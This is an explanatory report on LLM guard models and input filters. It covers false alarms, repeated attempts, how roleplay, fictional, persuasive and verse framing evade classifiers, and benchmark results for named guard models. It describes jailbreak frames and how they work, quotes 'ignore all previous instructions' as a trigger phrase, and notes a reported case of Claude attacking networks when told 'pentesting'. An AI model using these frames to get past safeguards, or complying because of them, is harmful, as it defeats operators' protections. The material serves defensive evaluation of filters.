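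An operator can also improve precision by choosing where to run the filter. Jacob and colleagues point out that people who chat directly with a model are unlikely to plant instructions against themselves, so an injection alarm on such a message is almost always false. A developer who scans only the documents an application retrieves therefore has an easier task than a model provider who scans everything. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which discusses defences against impersonation and fraud, recommends limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks are a larger share of cases and a false alarm does less harm than the attack a check might prevent.

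### Harmless texts that contain trigger words

Some harmless texts trigger false alarms more often than others. Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject to measure how strongly injection detectors react to particular words. They ranked words by how often they occur in known injections and in ordinary prompts, then picked those that ranked much higher in the injections. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words, leaving 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences using these words, and the team checked the results by hand. The set has 339 texts, of which 113 contain one trigger word, 113 contain two and 113 contain three.

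| Detector | Harmless trigger-word texts passed | Attacks caught in other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0.88% | 97.10% |
| Deepset | 5.31% | 91.50% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 56.64% | 48.60% |
| Lakera Guard | 87.61% | 53.19% |
| PIGuard | 87.32% | 77.39% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.71% | 28.28% |

Prompt Guard flagged all but three of the 339 harmless texts, so its high detection rate is little evidence that it can tell an attack from a harmless sentence containing the word "ignore". Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged only one harmless text but missed most of the attacks, which is unsurprising because it was trained to find harmful content rather than injected instructions.

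More training data can make this bias worse. When Li and Liu added their synthetic injections to the training set, PIGuard's detection rate rose from 70.17% to 75.95%, but the share of NotInject texts it let through fell from 75.22% to 64.31%. To correct this, they added harmless sentences built around the tokens the model wrongly flagged, which raised that share to 87.32% without reducing detection. A more general method for removing such shortcuts did almost as well on NotInject but lowered the detection rate to 65.53%.

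Several newer guard models do much better on this test. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the texts with one trigger word and 2.65% of those with three. Granite Guardian was the most sensitive of the models compared, flagging 1.77% and 10.62% respectively. ShieldGemma raised no false alarms.

However, a good score on NotInject doesn't show that a guard model rarely over-blocks. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models on prompts and on language models' written reasoning and final answers. The ShieldGemma models had a much higher false positive rate than miss rate in all three. ARBITER's false positive rate varies widely between test sets. The version trained on WildGuardMix wrongly flagged 4.80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Islam and colleagues conclude that this version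 has no tendency to over-refuse, but it also wrongly flagged more than a third of the safe prompts in AEGIS2.0.

### Who gets the false alarms

A low overall false positive rate can hide a high rate for one group of users. Suppose that, of the 999,000 harmless requests in the invented example, 20,000 come from novelists and security staff, who often write about crime or attacks for good reasons. If the filter blocks 30% of their requests and 0.4% of everyone else's, its overall false positive rate is about 1%. This group sends 2% of the harmless requests but receives about 60% of the false alarms.

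SelfDefend, one of the filters tested in *SelfGrader*, shows a similar pattern. Its false positive rate averaged 6.50% over four sets of harmless prompts. It wrongly blocked almost none of the mathematics problems, 1.21% of the programming tasks and 3.72% of the general instructions, but 21% of the prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound toxic. The average counts each set equally, although OR-Bench supplied almost half the prompts. Counting each prompt equally would give about 11%.

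*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors on harmless prompts about security. A detector that scored above 0.98 on F1 in an ordinary test wrongly blocked about a third of the prompts taken from public collections. Shire and Kim then tried every threshold from 0 to 1 on three types of detector they had trained themselves. No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while blocking at most 10% of the harmless prompts. At the most favourable thresholds, the detectors still blocked between 22.6% and 27.7% of them. Shire and Kim suggest that the detectors had learned to associate features of harmless security questions with attacks, in which case no threshold could separate the two.

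Shire and Kim also tried adding harmless prompts with suspicious wording to the training data. This eliminated almost all false alarms on test prompts like the ones they had written, but most of the false alarms on prompts from public collections remained. A developer who writes both the training examples and the test could therefore wrongly conclude that the problem is solved. Because Shire and Kim chose the prompts to provoke errors, the figure of one third does not estimate how often a security worker would be blocked in a normal week. They also did not test fiction.

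False alarm rates are lower on ordinary traffic, but false alarms would probably still outnumber attacks. *PGuard* (2026) reports that its filters blocked an average of 3.69% to 5.05% of harmless text queries from real-world traffic, depending on the version, and that two versions of Qwen3Guard blocked more. In the invented example, which contains only 1,000 attacks, even a rate of 3.69% would mean about 37,000 wrongly blocked requests.

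An operator who combines safeguards gets the false alarms of each one. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt gets no answer, whether a filter or the protected model is responsible. On a set of 100 harmless prompts, the false refusal rate was 8% with no safeguards and 26% with a guard model in front of the protected model. For 56% of the prompts, at least one of six other safeguards led to a refusal. If the model itself refuses, the user may be able to rephrase the question, since the model has read it and can respond to an explanation. Shire and Kim note that a filter's block is final because the request never reaches the model.

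### Repeated attempts

A miss rate describes a single attempt, but an attacker can usually try again. If a filter misses 5% of attacks and every attempt is independent, the chance of getting at least one of n attempts past it is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance that at least one attempt gets through is then about 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. At the higher threshold in the invented example, where the miss rate is 40%, it reaches 92% after five attempts. An operator who raises the threshold to reduce false alarms for harmless users therefore also greatly reduces the number of attempts an attacker is likely to need.

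An attack that gets past the filter can still fail, because the protected model may refuse it. If the model refuses half of the attacks that reach it, the chance of success per attempt falls to 2.5%, and an attacker needs 91 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success.

Real attempts are not independent, though. A filter normally gives the same text the same score each time, so resending a message gains nothing, and small variations on it may fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, a 5% miss rate could mean that the filter always misses one in twenty types of attack and always catches the rest. An attacker who picks a type at random and never changes it would then have a 5% chance of success, however many times they tried.

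However, attackers can learn from refusals. An adaptive attacker drops the wording that failed and builds on whatever got further, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than earlier ones. Once a wording works, the attacker can reuse and share it until the developer updates the filter.

The tests in *SelfGrader* give some indication of how much feedback helps attackers. With Llama Guard checking prompts for a small Llama 3 model, six common kinds of attack succeeded 9.2% of the time on average, while three kinds that revise their prompts in response to feedback succeeded 43% of the time. The gap was even wider without a filter (10% and 51%), so most of it had little to do with Llama Guard, which let through a smaller share of the feedback-driven prompts (61%) than of the common ones (70%). The feedback seems mainly to have helped the attacks find prompts that the protected model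 would answer. Searching for text that would make Llama Guard label a prompt safe didn't help, since the filter let through 47.1% of a set of jailbreaks with the added text and 56.2% without it.

Operators can limit the number of attempts. If the filter misses 5% of attacks and the operator bans an account after three blocked messages, an attacker has a 14% chance of getting something past the filter before losing the account, assuming independent attempts. Making 45 attempts would take 15 accounts, so a ban's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to open new accounts. A limit of ten messages a day would spread 45 attempts over five days, which gives the operator time to notice the pattern, but it doesn't change the odds of any single attempt.

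Bans also make false alarms more harmful. With a false positive rate of 1%, a customer who sends 100 harmless messages has about an 8% chance of being blocked three times and losing the account. At 0.05%, the chance is about 1 in 50,000. If someone's work leads the filter to block 21% of their messages, the rate at which SelfDefend blocked the OR-Bench prompts, the chance is already 35% after ten messages. To ban accounts automatically, an operator therefore needs a very low false positive rate for every group of users. Otherwise, a person needs to review the blocked messages before each ban.

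Neither measure does much against prompt injection. Someone who plants instructions in a product review doesn't need an account with the chatbot, and banning the customer whose question retrieved the review would punish the wrong person. If the shop uses a detector that anyone can download, the attacker can test thousands of wordings on a private copy, then publish one that passes.

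## Why roleplay and fictional framing mislead a classifier

In the threshold example, the shop's filter scored the request for a short story containing the staff discount code below a harmless message about a forgotten password, so no threshold could classify both correctly. Framing attacks often cause this kind of error, for reasons that depend partly on the frame.

### Types of frame

Published taxonomies group the frames differently but mostly describe the same ones. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by how they work. One family contains roleplay, fiction and "benign context framing", which presents a request as, for example, academic research or a controlled experiment. Appeals to authority and emotion belong to another family, persuasion. *Anyone Can Jailbreak* (Mustafa, Ye et al., 2025) makes posing as an expert its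 own category. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a small encoder for filtering, has separate labels for roleplay and hypothetical questions.

| Frame | What it changes | Version of the request for the discount code |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Who the model is supposed to be | The chatbot must answer as a retired shop assistant who keeps no secrets |
| Fictional world | Where the events take place | An assistant in a short story reads the code aloud |
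| Hypothetical | Whether the request counts as real | Which code would a chatbot without rules give out? |
| Professional or research purpose | Why the user wants the answer | An auditor needs the code to check the tills |
| Authority or emotion | What pressure the model is under | The manager has approved it, or a child will go without a present |
| Verse or metaphor | How the user words the request | A riddle about the word that halves the price for those who wear the apron |

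Users can combine professional and fictional frames. In one attack that Mustafa and colleagues tested, the user claims to be an author who needs technical detail for a believable character.

*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known classification of persuasive frames, which dates from the period of GPT-4 and Llama 2. It lists 40 persuasion techniques under 13 strategies, drawn from psychology, sociology, marketing and communication research. The techniques include logical appeal, expert endorsement, storytelling, time pressure and threats. Zeng and colleagues distinguish persuasion from roleplay and imaginary scenes, but the boundary is blurred. In their example of misrepresentation, a user claims to be a forensic scientist, which would be a professional frame in other taxonomies.

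Role play and similar frames are the obvious choice for people without technical tools. Giarrusso and colleagues gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on Italian and English text. Of the 1,364 conversations, 51% used role play, fiction or a benign context. These attempts succeeded 15.1% of the time, compared with 14.4% for persuasion and 6.4% for requests with no technique. Many conversations combined several techniques, so the figures do not isolate the effect of any one.

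### The frame removes or dilutes the warning signs

A frame can change a filter's score by changing which words appear in the message. Suppose the shop uses a linear classifier with invented weights. It starts from a bias of −3, adds 4 for the phrase "ignore your rules" and 2.5 for "the code", and subtracts 1 each for "scene" and "character". The sigmoid function turns the total into a score between 0 and 1.

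A customer who tells the chatbot to ignore its rules and hand over the code gets

−3 + 4 + 2.5 = 3.5, and σ(3.5) ≈ 0.97

A customer who asks for a scene in which a character reads out the code gets

−3 + 2.5 − 1 − 1 = −2.5, and σ(−2.5) ≈ 0.08

Most of the drop comes from leaving out "ignore your rules", which the story doesn't need. That alone would lower the total to −0.5 and the score to 0.38, below a threshold of 0.5. The two words associated with fiction lower the score further.

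A customer's question about where to enter the code at the checkout also scores 0.38. To catch the story, the operator would need a threshold below 0.08, which would also block this question and almost every other message that mentions the code.

Length can also weaken the signal. Standard TF–IDF software scales each message's word values so that long and short messages are comparable. If every word is different and has equal weight, each gets a value of 0.32 in a ten-word message and 0.03 in a 1,000-word story. A suspicious phrase therefore counts for a tenth as much in the story.

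Encoders take context into account, but they seem to have a similar problem. *GLiGuard* examines some of its model's errors by hand and finds harmful requests, set inside elaborate stories and roleplay personas, that the model had classified as safe. In one, the user cast the model as a renowned author writing a cyberpunk novel about a rogue programmer. The paper suggests that the length and sophistication of the narrative diluted the signs of harm, but this is an interpretation of examples, which it did not test by, say, shortening the stories.

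### The classifier knows old templates and harmless stories

The negative weights for "scene" and "character" in the invented filter rest on an assumption about its training data. If most of the story requests in that data are harmless, the classifier will tend to associate the vocabulary of fiction with harmless requests. Other data could have the opposite effect. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, extracted the most common keywords from a set of jailbreaks, nearly all from the collection by Shen and colleagues. The keywords included "character" and "dialogue", along with "ChatGPT", "OpenAI", "DAN", "guidelines" and "ethics". A filter trained on those prompts might give "character" a higher weight, and it could then flag requests from novelists.

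Hawkins and colleagues conclude that explicit references to the model and its rules may be a sign of a jailbreak. This fits the persona prompts of 2022–23, which took hundreds of words to describe an AI without restrictions. The customer's story about a shop assistant doesn't need to mention an AI, a company or a guideline, so it lacks the features that best identified those older attacks.

Persuasive prompts are also hard to recognise by their form. Zeng and colleagues trained a model to rewrite harmful requests using each of their 40 techniques, and they note that the rewritten prompts follow no fixed template. A filter can learn the opening lines of DAN from a few dozen copies, but there are many ways to say that a manager has approved a request.

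Relying on templates also causes false alarms. GLiGuard flagged a prompt that told the model to ignore all previous instructions and act as an experienced marketer. The wording resembled a jailbreak, but the user only wanted marketing help.

### The text may not settle the label

Even a classifier that interpreted every word correctly would make some errors, because people with different purposes can send the same text. If 48 novelists and two attackers send the same sentence, the classifier must either block 48 harmless requests or let two attacks through.

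The same problem arises when users claim a professional purpose. The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that researchers at the security company LayerX found Anthropic's Claude would attack a computer network if they said they were "pentesting", which means testing a network's defences with a simulated attack. Security staff have good reason to say the same thing. According to the newspaper, closing the loophole might stop hackers from using Claude this way, but it could also stop companies from defending their networks.

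In the discount code example, harm depends more on what the answer contains than on why the customer asked. A story in which the assistant reads out an invented code is harmless, but the same story with the real code gives it away, whoever asked for it. If the customer asks only for a scene in which an assistant reads out "the code", either story would fit the request, and an input filter must decide whether to allow it before the protected model has written an answer.

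Human annotators have the same difficulty. One benchmark used to test GLiGuard labels as unsafe a request for the driver's licence number of Frodo Baggins, a character in *The Lord of the Rings*. The GLiGuard team considered the label debatable because no such number exists. Other apparent misses included fragments such as "Yes, that is the one", which annotators had labelled using the whole conversation, which the classifier never received.

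Giarrusso and colleagues avoided part of the problem when they tested GPT-5 as a jailbreak detector. They left out conversations in which some of their students had tried to make Minerva reveal a secret word, because judging malicious intent in them was subjective. The students' task was much like getting the discount code out of the chatbot.

### The protected model may detect what the filter misses

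A filter is often much smaller than the model it protects, because it has to run quickly and use little compute. The protected model may therefore be able to interpret a metaphor or follow a long story that the filter cannot. The riddle about those who wear the apron contains neither "discount" nor "code", so a small filter might not flag it, while a large model solves the riddle and answers.

There is also evidence that models internally represent harm in requests they go on to answer. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Chat models process a user's message followed by a few special tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. Zhao and colleagues recorded the hidden states at the last token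 of the message and at the last special token.

At each position, they averaged the hidden states for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then compared the hidden state h of a new request with the two averages:

s = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which increases as the directions of two lists of numbers get closer. A positive s means the request is closer to the harmful group.

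The informative cases were those where the model wrongly answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the user's message, the hidden states of harmful requests were mostly closer to the harmful group, even when the model went on to answer. At the last special token, hidden states instead grouped by whether the model would refuse, regardless of what the request contained.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the two signals had different effects. They subtracted one average from the other at each position to get a "harmfulness direction" and a "refusal direction". They then appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the hidden states changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", meaning the model now classified the requests as harmful, while adding the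 refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". A model can therefore have an internal signal that a request is harmful without refusing it.

The team turned the harmfulness signal into a detector and compared it with Llama Guard 3 on prompts that had succeeded as jailbreaks.

| Protected model | Persuasion caught by Llama Guard 3 | Persuasion caught by the model's own signal | Templates caught by Llama Guard 3 | Templates caught by the model's own signal |
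|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.0% | 41.6% | 76.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 6.8% | 65.0% | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2, 7B | 17.8% | 75.0% | 91.4% | 53.5% |

Llama Guard 3 has eight billion parameters, at least as many as the models it was guarding, so size alone can't explain its poor results on persuasion. The internal signal also did better on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, classifying between 78.5% and 100% of them correctly, so its advantage didn't come simply from flagging everything.

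The harmfulness signal still missed between a quarter and more than half of the persuasive prompts. Zhao and colleagues found that persuasion sometimes lowered the signal. When that happened, the protected model had no better information than the filter. On Qwen2, Llama Guard 3 was also clearly better than the signal at catching jailbreak templates.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that jailbreaks and harmless prompts become reliably separable in a model's early layers, and suggests that the model encodes adversarial intent soon after it takes in the text. But the separability is weaker evidence of understanding than this suggests, because a simple classifier based on word frequencies (TF–IDF) also separated jailbreaks from ordinary prompts well in tests by Hawkins and colleagues (AUROC 0.954). The early layers may be responding mainly to the distinctive wording of well-known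 jailbreaks.

### Misleading the filter and persuading the model

To succeed, a framed request has to score below the filter's threshold and then get the protected model to comply, and a frame may do only one of these.

Wei and colleagues (2023), cited by Giarrusso and colleagues, traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. The first is competing objectives, where the prompt sets a goal, such as staying in character, that conflicts with the model's safety rules. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the prompt is so unlike the examples used in safety training that the training has little effect on the model's response.

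Only mismatched generalisation applies to a small encoder, because it has no role or instructions for a prompt to override. A sad story about a child's birthday present can lower its score only if the words resemble harmless text in its training data.

A guard built from a chat model can have both weaknesses, because it can still follow instructions and answer questions to some extent. In tests reported in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 13.6% of its responses, and a version of Granite Guardian did so in 11.1%. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) suggests that stories and games make models more likely to comply because the models may treat their policies as not applying inside the fiction. A guard model that applies a written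 policy might make the same mistake with a story, though the paper's suggestion is about models that answer requests, not classifiers.

The frames that work best on the protected model are not always the hardest to filter. DAN prompts succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations with Minerva, a high rate for that experiment, but the training data of any filter built on public jailbreaks will include hundreds of similar texts. Posing as an expert can be harder to filter because the request can look like ordinary work, but when Mustafa and colleagues tried it in 2025, recent versions of most models refused outright. They found that fictional scenarios still worked, although developers appeared to have made significant fixes.

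Mustafa and colleagues also say that fictional and expert frames are aimed mainly at the checks on a user's input. They inferred this from their own diagram of a moderation system, because most companies don't publish theirs, so it is a hypothesis about where the attacks succeed.

Zeng and colleagues tested persuasion on the protected model. Within ten trials, their rewritten prompts got Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to give harmful answers to at least 92% of 50 requests. Each trial could use all 40 persuasion techniques, so an attack could take up to 400 prompts. Against Claude 1 and Claude 2, the success rate after three trials was 0%. All these models are now obsolete, but the contrast shows how much the success of persuasion depended on how each developer had trained its model.

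Zeng and colleagues also tried defences that alter the prompt. Rephrasing it before the model read it cut the attack success rate from 92% to 34% on Llama 2, but only to 60% on GPT-4. It likely helped less on GPT-4 because a paraphrase preserves much of the argument, which GPT-4 could still follow.

### The adversarial poetry study

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi et al., 2025) is the largest test of verse as a jailbreak frame. It tested 25 models from nine companies, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Each prompt was a single message, with no follow-up and no adjustment for the model being attacked.

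The team first wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each containing a harmful request. Eight concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers, six concerned cyberattacks, and the rest concerned manipulation or loss of control over AI. The paper prints a harmless substitute in which a few lines about a baker's oven lead to an instruction to describe how to make a layered cake. The real poems succeeded 62% of the time on average. The rate was 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 10% for GPT-5 and 0% for GPT-5 nano.

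Twenty poems by skilled attackers are weak evidence about verse in general, so the team also had the model DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 harmful prompts into verse. The prompts came from a benchmark by MLCommons, an industry consortium. DeepSeek-R1 received a fixed set of instructions and five of the team's own poems as examples of style. The team could then compare the same requests in prose and verse.

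| Models from | Success in prose | Success in verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.90% | 72.04% |
| Google | 8.86% | 65.76% |
| Meta | 8.32% | 46.51% |
| OpenAI | 1.76% | 8.71% |
| Anthropic | 2.11% | 5.24% |
| All nine companies | 8.08% | 43.07% |

The word "universal" in the title is too strong. Verse raised the success rate for 24 of the 25 models but lowered it from 2.27% to 0.60% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The effect also varied widely by developer.

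Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and people checked a sample. All three were also among the models being tested. An answer counted as unsafe if it engaged compliantly with a harmful request in any way, so a successful attack did not always give the attacker usable instructions.

The study's main limitation is that it did not test input filters separately. Bisconti and colleagues queried the models through the companies' standard interfaces with default safety settings, and say they did not assess downstream filters or additional safety layers. If a company's default settings included a filter, a successful poem got past it, but the results do not show whether there was one. The results show that verse makes many models more likely to comply, but they do not provide a miss rate for any classifier. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in The Indian Express made a related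 point about the company's layers of protection, saying that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others".

It is also unclear which feature of the poems caused the effect, because they differ from the original prompts in metre, metaphor, vocabulary and narrative, and the team did not vary these separately. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) links the result to the earlier idea that safety measures fail to recognise harmful intent outside "instructional prose". This explanation is reasonable and would apply to classifiers trained mainly on prose as well as to the models.

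In the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families, the smaller models resisted the handwritten poems better, possibly because they could not work out what the poems were asking for. Size is at most part of the explanation, since OpenAI's two open models showed the reverse, with attack success rates of 65% for the smaller and 50% for the larger. But although a model can't carry out a request it doesn't understand, a filter that fails to understand a poem may let it through to a model that does.

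### How far training on framed examples helps

Developers can add framed attacks to the training data so that a classifier learns to recognise them. Hawkins and colleagues tested whether this also helps with unfamiliar types of jailbreak. They fine-tuned BERT, an older encoder, on every type except one and tested it on the missing type.

| Type left out of training | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Character roleplay | 4% |
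| Claiming that the model is a superior version | 0% |
| Claiming that the model is in an administrator mode | 0% |
| Claiming that the model is already jailbroken | 4% |
| Ethical appeal | 8% |

These low miss rates show that a classifier can learn something that several jailbreak strategies share. However, the three kinds of claim about the model are closely related, so leaving one out of the training data still left two similar kinds in. Ethical appeals were the most distinctive type and had the highest miss rate. A classifier had also assigned most of the type labels, with a reported accuracy above 80% for every label, so some examples of the "missing" type may have remained in the training data. All the jailbreaks came from the same two collections, so they probably shared vocabulary and style.

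Classifiers usually do worse on datasets they weren't trained on. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. Standard cross-validation, which mixes prompts from every dataset in both training and testing, gave AUROC scores 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than tests on a dataset left out of training. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts tied to particular datasets. The exact figures may not apply to filters that read text instead of activations, but text also contains many clues about which dataset a prompt came from.

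GLiGuard was trained to predict which jailbreak strategy a prompt uses, as well as whether the prompt is safe. GPT-4.1 supplied the strategy labels, assigning each harmful prompt one of 11 strategies, including roleplay and hypothetical scenarios. GLiGuard still missed harmful requests inside long stories. Letting a predicted strategy override a verdict of "safe" raised the average F1 across five benchmarks only from 87.0 to 87.2. On one benchmark, F1 fell from 73.0 to 70.3 because of extra false alarms.

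The team's labelling may be part of the reason. The team automatically labelled every harmless prompt "benign", even if it was a roleplay or a story, so the model had no harmless examples labelled as fiction. Such examples might have helped it separate the fictional frame from the request.

A description of the frames can help a large general-purpose model detect jailbreaks without retraining. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the users' messages from 91 successful jailbreaks of Minerva and asked whether each user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 detected 65.9% without their taxonomy and 78.0% with it. It missed 18 of the 91 both times, even though it was far more capable than a typical filter and could read all the user's messages in the conversation. The test included no harmless conversations, so it does not measure how often the taxonomy would lead GPT-5 to flag harmless users, such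 as novelists.

New frames are also easy to invent. The Indian Express quotes Bisconti as saying that poetry is just one way to restyle a prompt, and his team plans to test archaic, bureaucratic and surrealist writing. Adding thousands of poems to a filter's training data may improve its handling of poems without improving its handling of requests written in bureaucratic language.

Corll's method pairs attacks with harmless texts on the same topic and in the same format, which could be more useful here than adding attacks alone. If every framed attack had a harmless counterpart of the same genre and length, the classifier could not tell them apart by the presence of a story. For the shop, one prompt might ask for a scene in which an assistant reads out the real discount code, and its counterpart might ask for the same scene with an invented code.

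## How often framed requests are missed, and how serious a miss is

Published miss rates for framed requests range from under 4% to almost 90%. Some guard models are better than others, but the figures also depend on whether a model's developer could have trained it on the test prompts and on who decided which prompts count as attacks.

### Ten guard models on public and new prompts

Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, reported some of the highest miss rates. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (November 2025), he tested ten openly available guard models, including versions of Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard.

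Young used 1,445 English prompts and expected the models to block 935 and allow 510. Most came from public collections: 700 jailbreaks (many of them persona prompts from 2022–23 that Shen and colleagues had gathered), 100 plain harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, and 500 ordinary conversations. He added 145 new prompts. Ten were harmless, and most of the others presented a questionable request as business, research, a personal emergency or fiction. Each model judged each prompt once, and a program sorted the answers into "refuse" and "allow".

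Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, followed by WildGuard with 82.8% and Granite Guardian 3.3 with 81.0%. None of the other seven scored above 62.4%. But Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite Guardian 3.2's fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that operators should judge guard models mainly by how well they handle unfamiliar prompts.

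The size of these drops is misleading because the two sets contain different shares of harmless prompts. Ordinary conversations make up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts, but only 10 of the 145 new prompts are harmless. A filter that allowed everything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, even though it would be equally useless on both.

The last two columns below give estimates, based on Young's totals, of how many attacks each model caught in each set. They cover the nine models with published figures for both sets. The estimates assume that each model handled the ten new harmless prompts as accurately as the other harmless ones.

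| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Public attacks caught (estimate) | New attacks caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
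| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 25% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

The three most accurate models caught far fewer of the new attacks. But Llama Guard 3 8B caught about a fifth of the attacks in both sets, so nearly all of its reported 26-point drop comes from the change in the mix of prompts.

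Young suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 or the small Llama Guard 3 may be a better choice for operators who expect new attacks. Both caught about half of the new attacks but failed to clear more than a third of the harmless prompts. Granite Guardian 3.3 caught nearly as many and failed to clear only 12% of the harmless prompts, so it looks like the better choice on the same data.

The same trade-off also weakens Young's finding that smaller guard models did better than larger ones from the same family. Llama Guard 3 was more accurate overall with one billion parameters (59.9%) than with eight billion (48.4%), but the smaller model mishandled 35.9% of harmless prompts and the larger one only 2.7%. Lowering a model's threshold for flagging prompts would have much the same effect, so the result doesn't show that small models are better at telling attacks from harmless text.

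Contamination may explain part of the drop on new prompts. The public jailbreaks have been online for years, and developers may have trained their guard models on them, though Young says he cannot prove this. The models might instead have learned the style of public jailbreaks without being trained on these particular ones, or the new prompts might just be harder. Testing the models on new persona prompts in the style of 2022–23 would help distinguish these explanations. A model that had memorised the old prompts should do worse on the new persona prompts, while a model whose only weakness was professional framing should do about as well on both.

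### Corporate, research and fictional frames

Young also reports how often the models let through each type of attack.

| Type of prompt | Number of prompts | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Edge cases of policy | 10 | 87.8% |
| Corporate framing | 28 | 87.3% |
| Emotional or social pressure | 10 | 82.2% |
| Complex scenarios | 10 | 81.1% |
| Research framing | 47 | 73.8% |
| Public jailbreaks, two collections | 700 | 45–46% |
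| Plain harmful requests | 100 | 7.8–24.4%, depending on the topic |

Fiction falls under the category of complex scenarios. Both printed examples ask for dangerous detail to make a story convincing, one for a thriller and the other for a video game. At least seven of the ten models failed on each of 291 prompts, and Young says most of these were old persona prompts such as DAN or requests framed as research.

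The models did even worse on corporate framing than the 87.3% figure suggests. The category percentages fit verdicts from nine models, not ten, which makes 252 verdicts on the 28 corporate prompts. The models let the prompt through in 220 of these, and another 24 counted as errors for some other reason, probably because the program could not read the answer as a verdict. That leaves eight correct answers. Young reports that Llama Guard 3 1B caught 25% of the corporate prompts, which is seven, so the other eight models together caught one. Llama Guard 3 1B also mishandled harmless prompts more often than it caught corporate ones, so its seven successes are poor evidence that it recognised anything.

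However, these are 28 prompts from one study, and Young acknowledges that he may have favoured attacks he expected to work. Because every model judged the same prompts, the 252 verdicts are much weaker evidence than 252 separate tests would be. He puts the margin of error for the whole new set at 8.2 percentage points either way, and the margin for any single category must be wider.

The study's prompt counts are also inconsistent. Its list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts, 100 more than the stated total, apparently because the analysis leaves out 100 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench. The two jailbreak collections have 500 and 200 prompts in one table but 401 and 299 in another, and a diagram shows 500 for JailbreakBench. These discrepancies don't change the main pattern, but they make the smaller figures hard to check.

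Young tested only single messages in English. He also left out commercial filters, whose terms of service restrict this kind of testing, so his results may not apply to the filters that large AI companies run on their own models.

### Attacks with an innocent reading

Some misses are disagreements about labels. In one prompt that Young wanted the models to block, the user asks which household chemicals people should never mix. Someone could use the answer to make a toxic gas, but it is also standard safety advice, and most operators would want their chatbot to give it. In another, the user asks how lockpicking works, for a locksmith's apprentice, and in a third, about the symptoms of common poisons, for a toxicology exam. In a prompt with a research frame, the user asks how a company would detect and counter a disinformation campaign.

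In one example of emotional pressure, a customer asks for help getting a refund after missing a shop's 30-day return limit because of a death in the family. The shop may prohibit late refunds, but, as with the staff discount code, the message contains nothing that a guard model checking for violence, fraud or hate should flag.

Young reports strong agreement among the people who labelled the new prompts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators therefore applied the same standard, though other operators may not share it.

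Other examples are much harder to defend, such as a request for ways to get confidential information out of a competitor's staff at a trade show. Young withheld his detailed attack templates to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't count how many of the missed requests are defensible. Among these rates, the 87.8% for edge cases is probably the least reliable measure of failed detection.

### Guard models that answered the prompt

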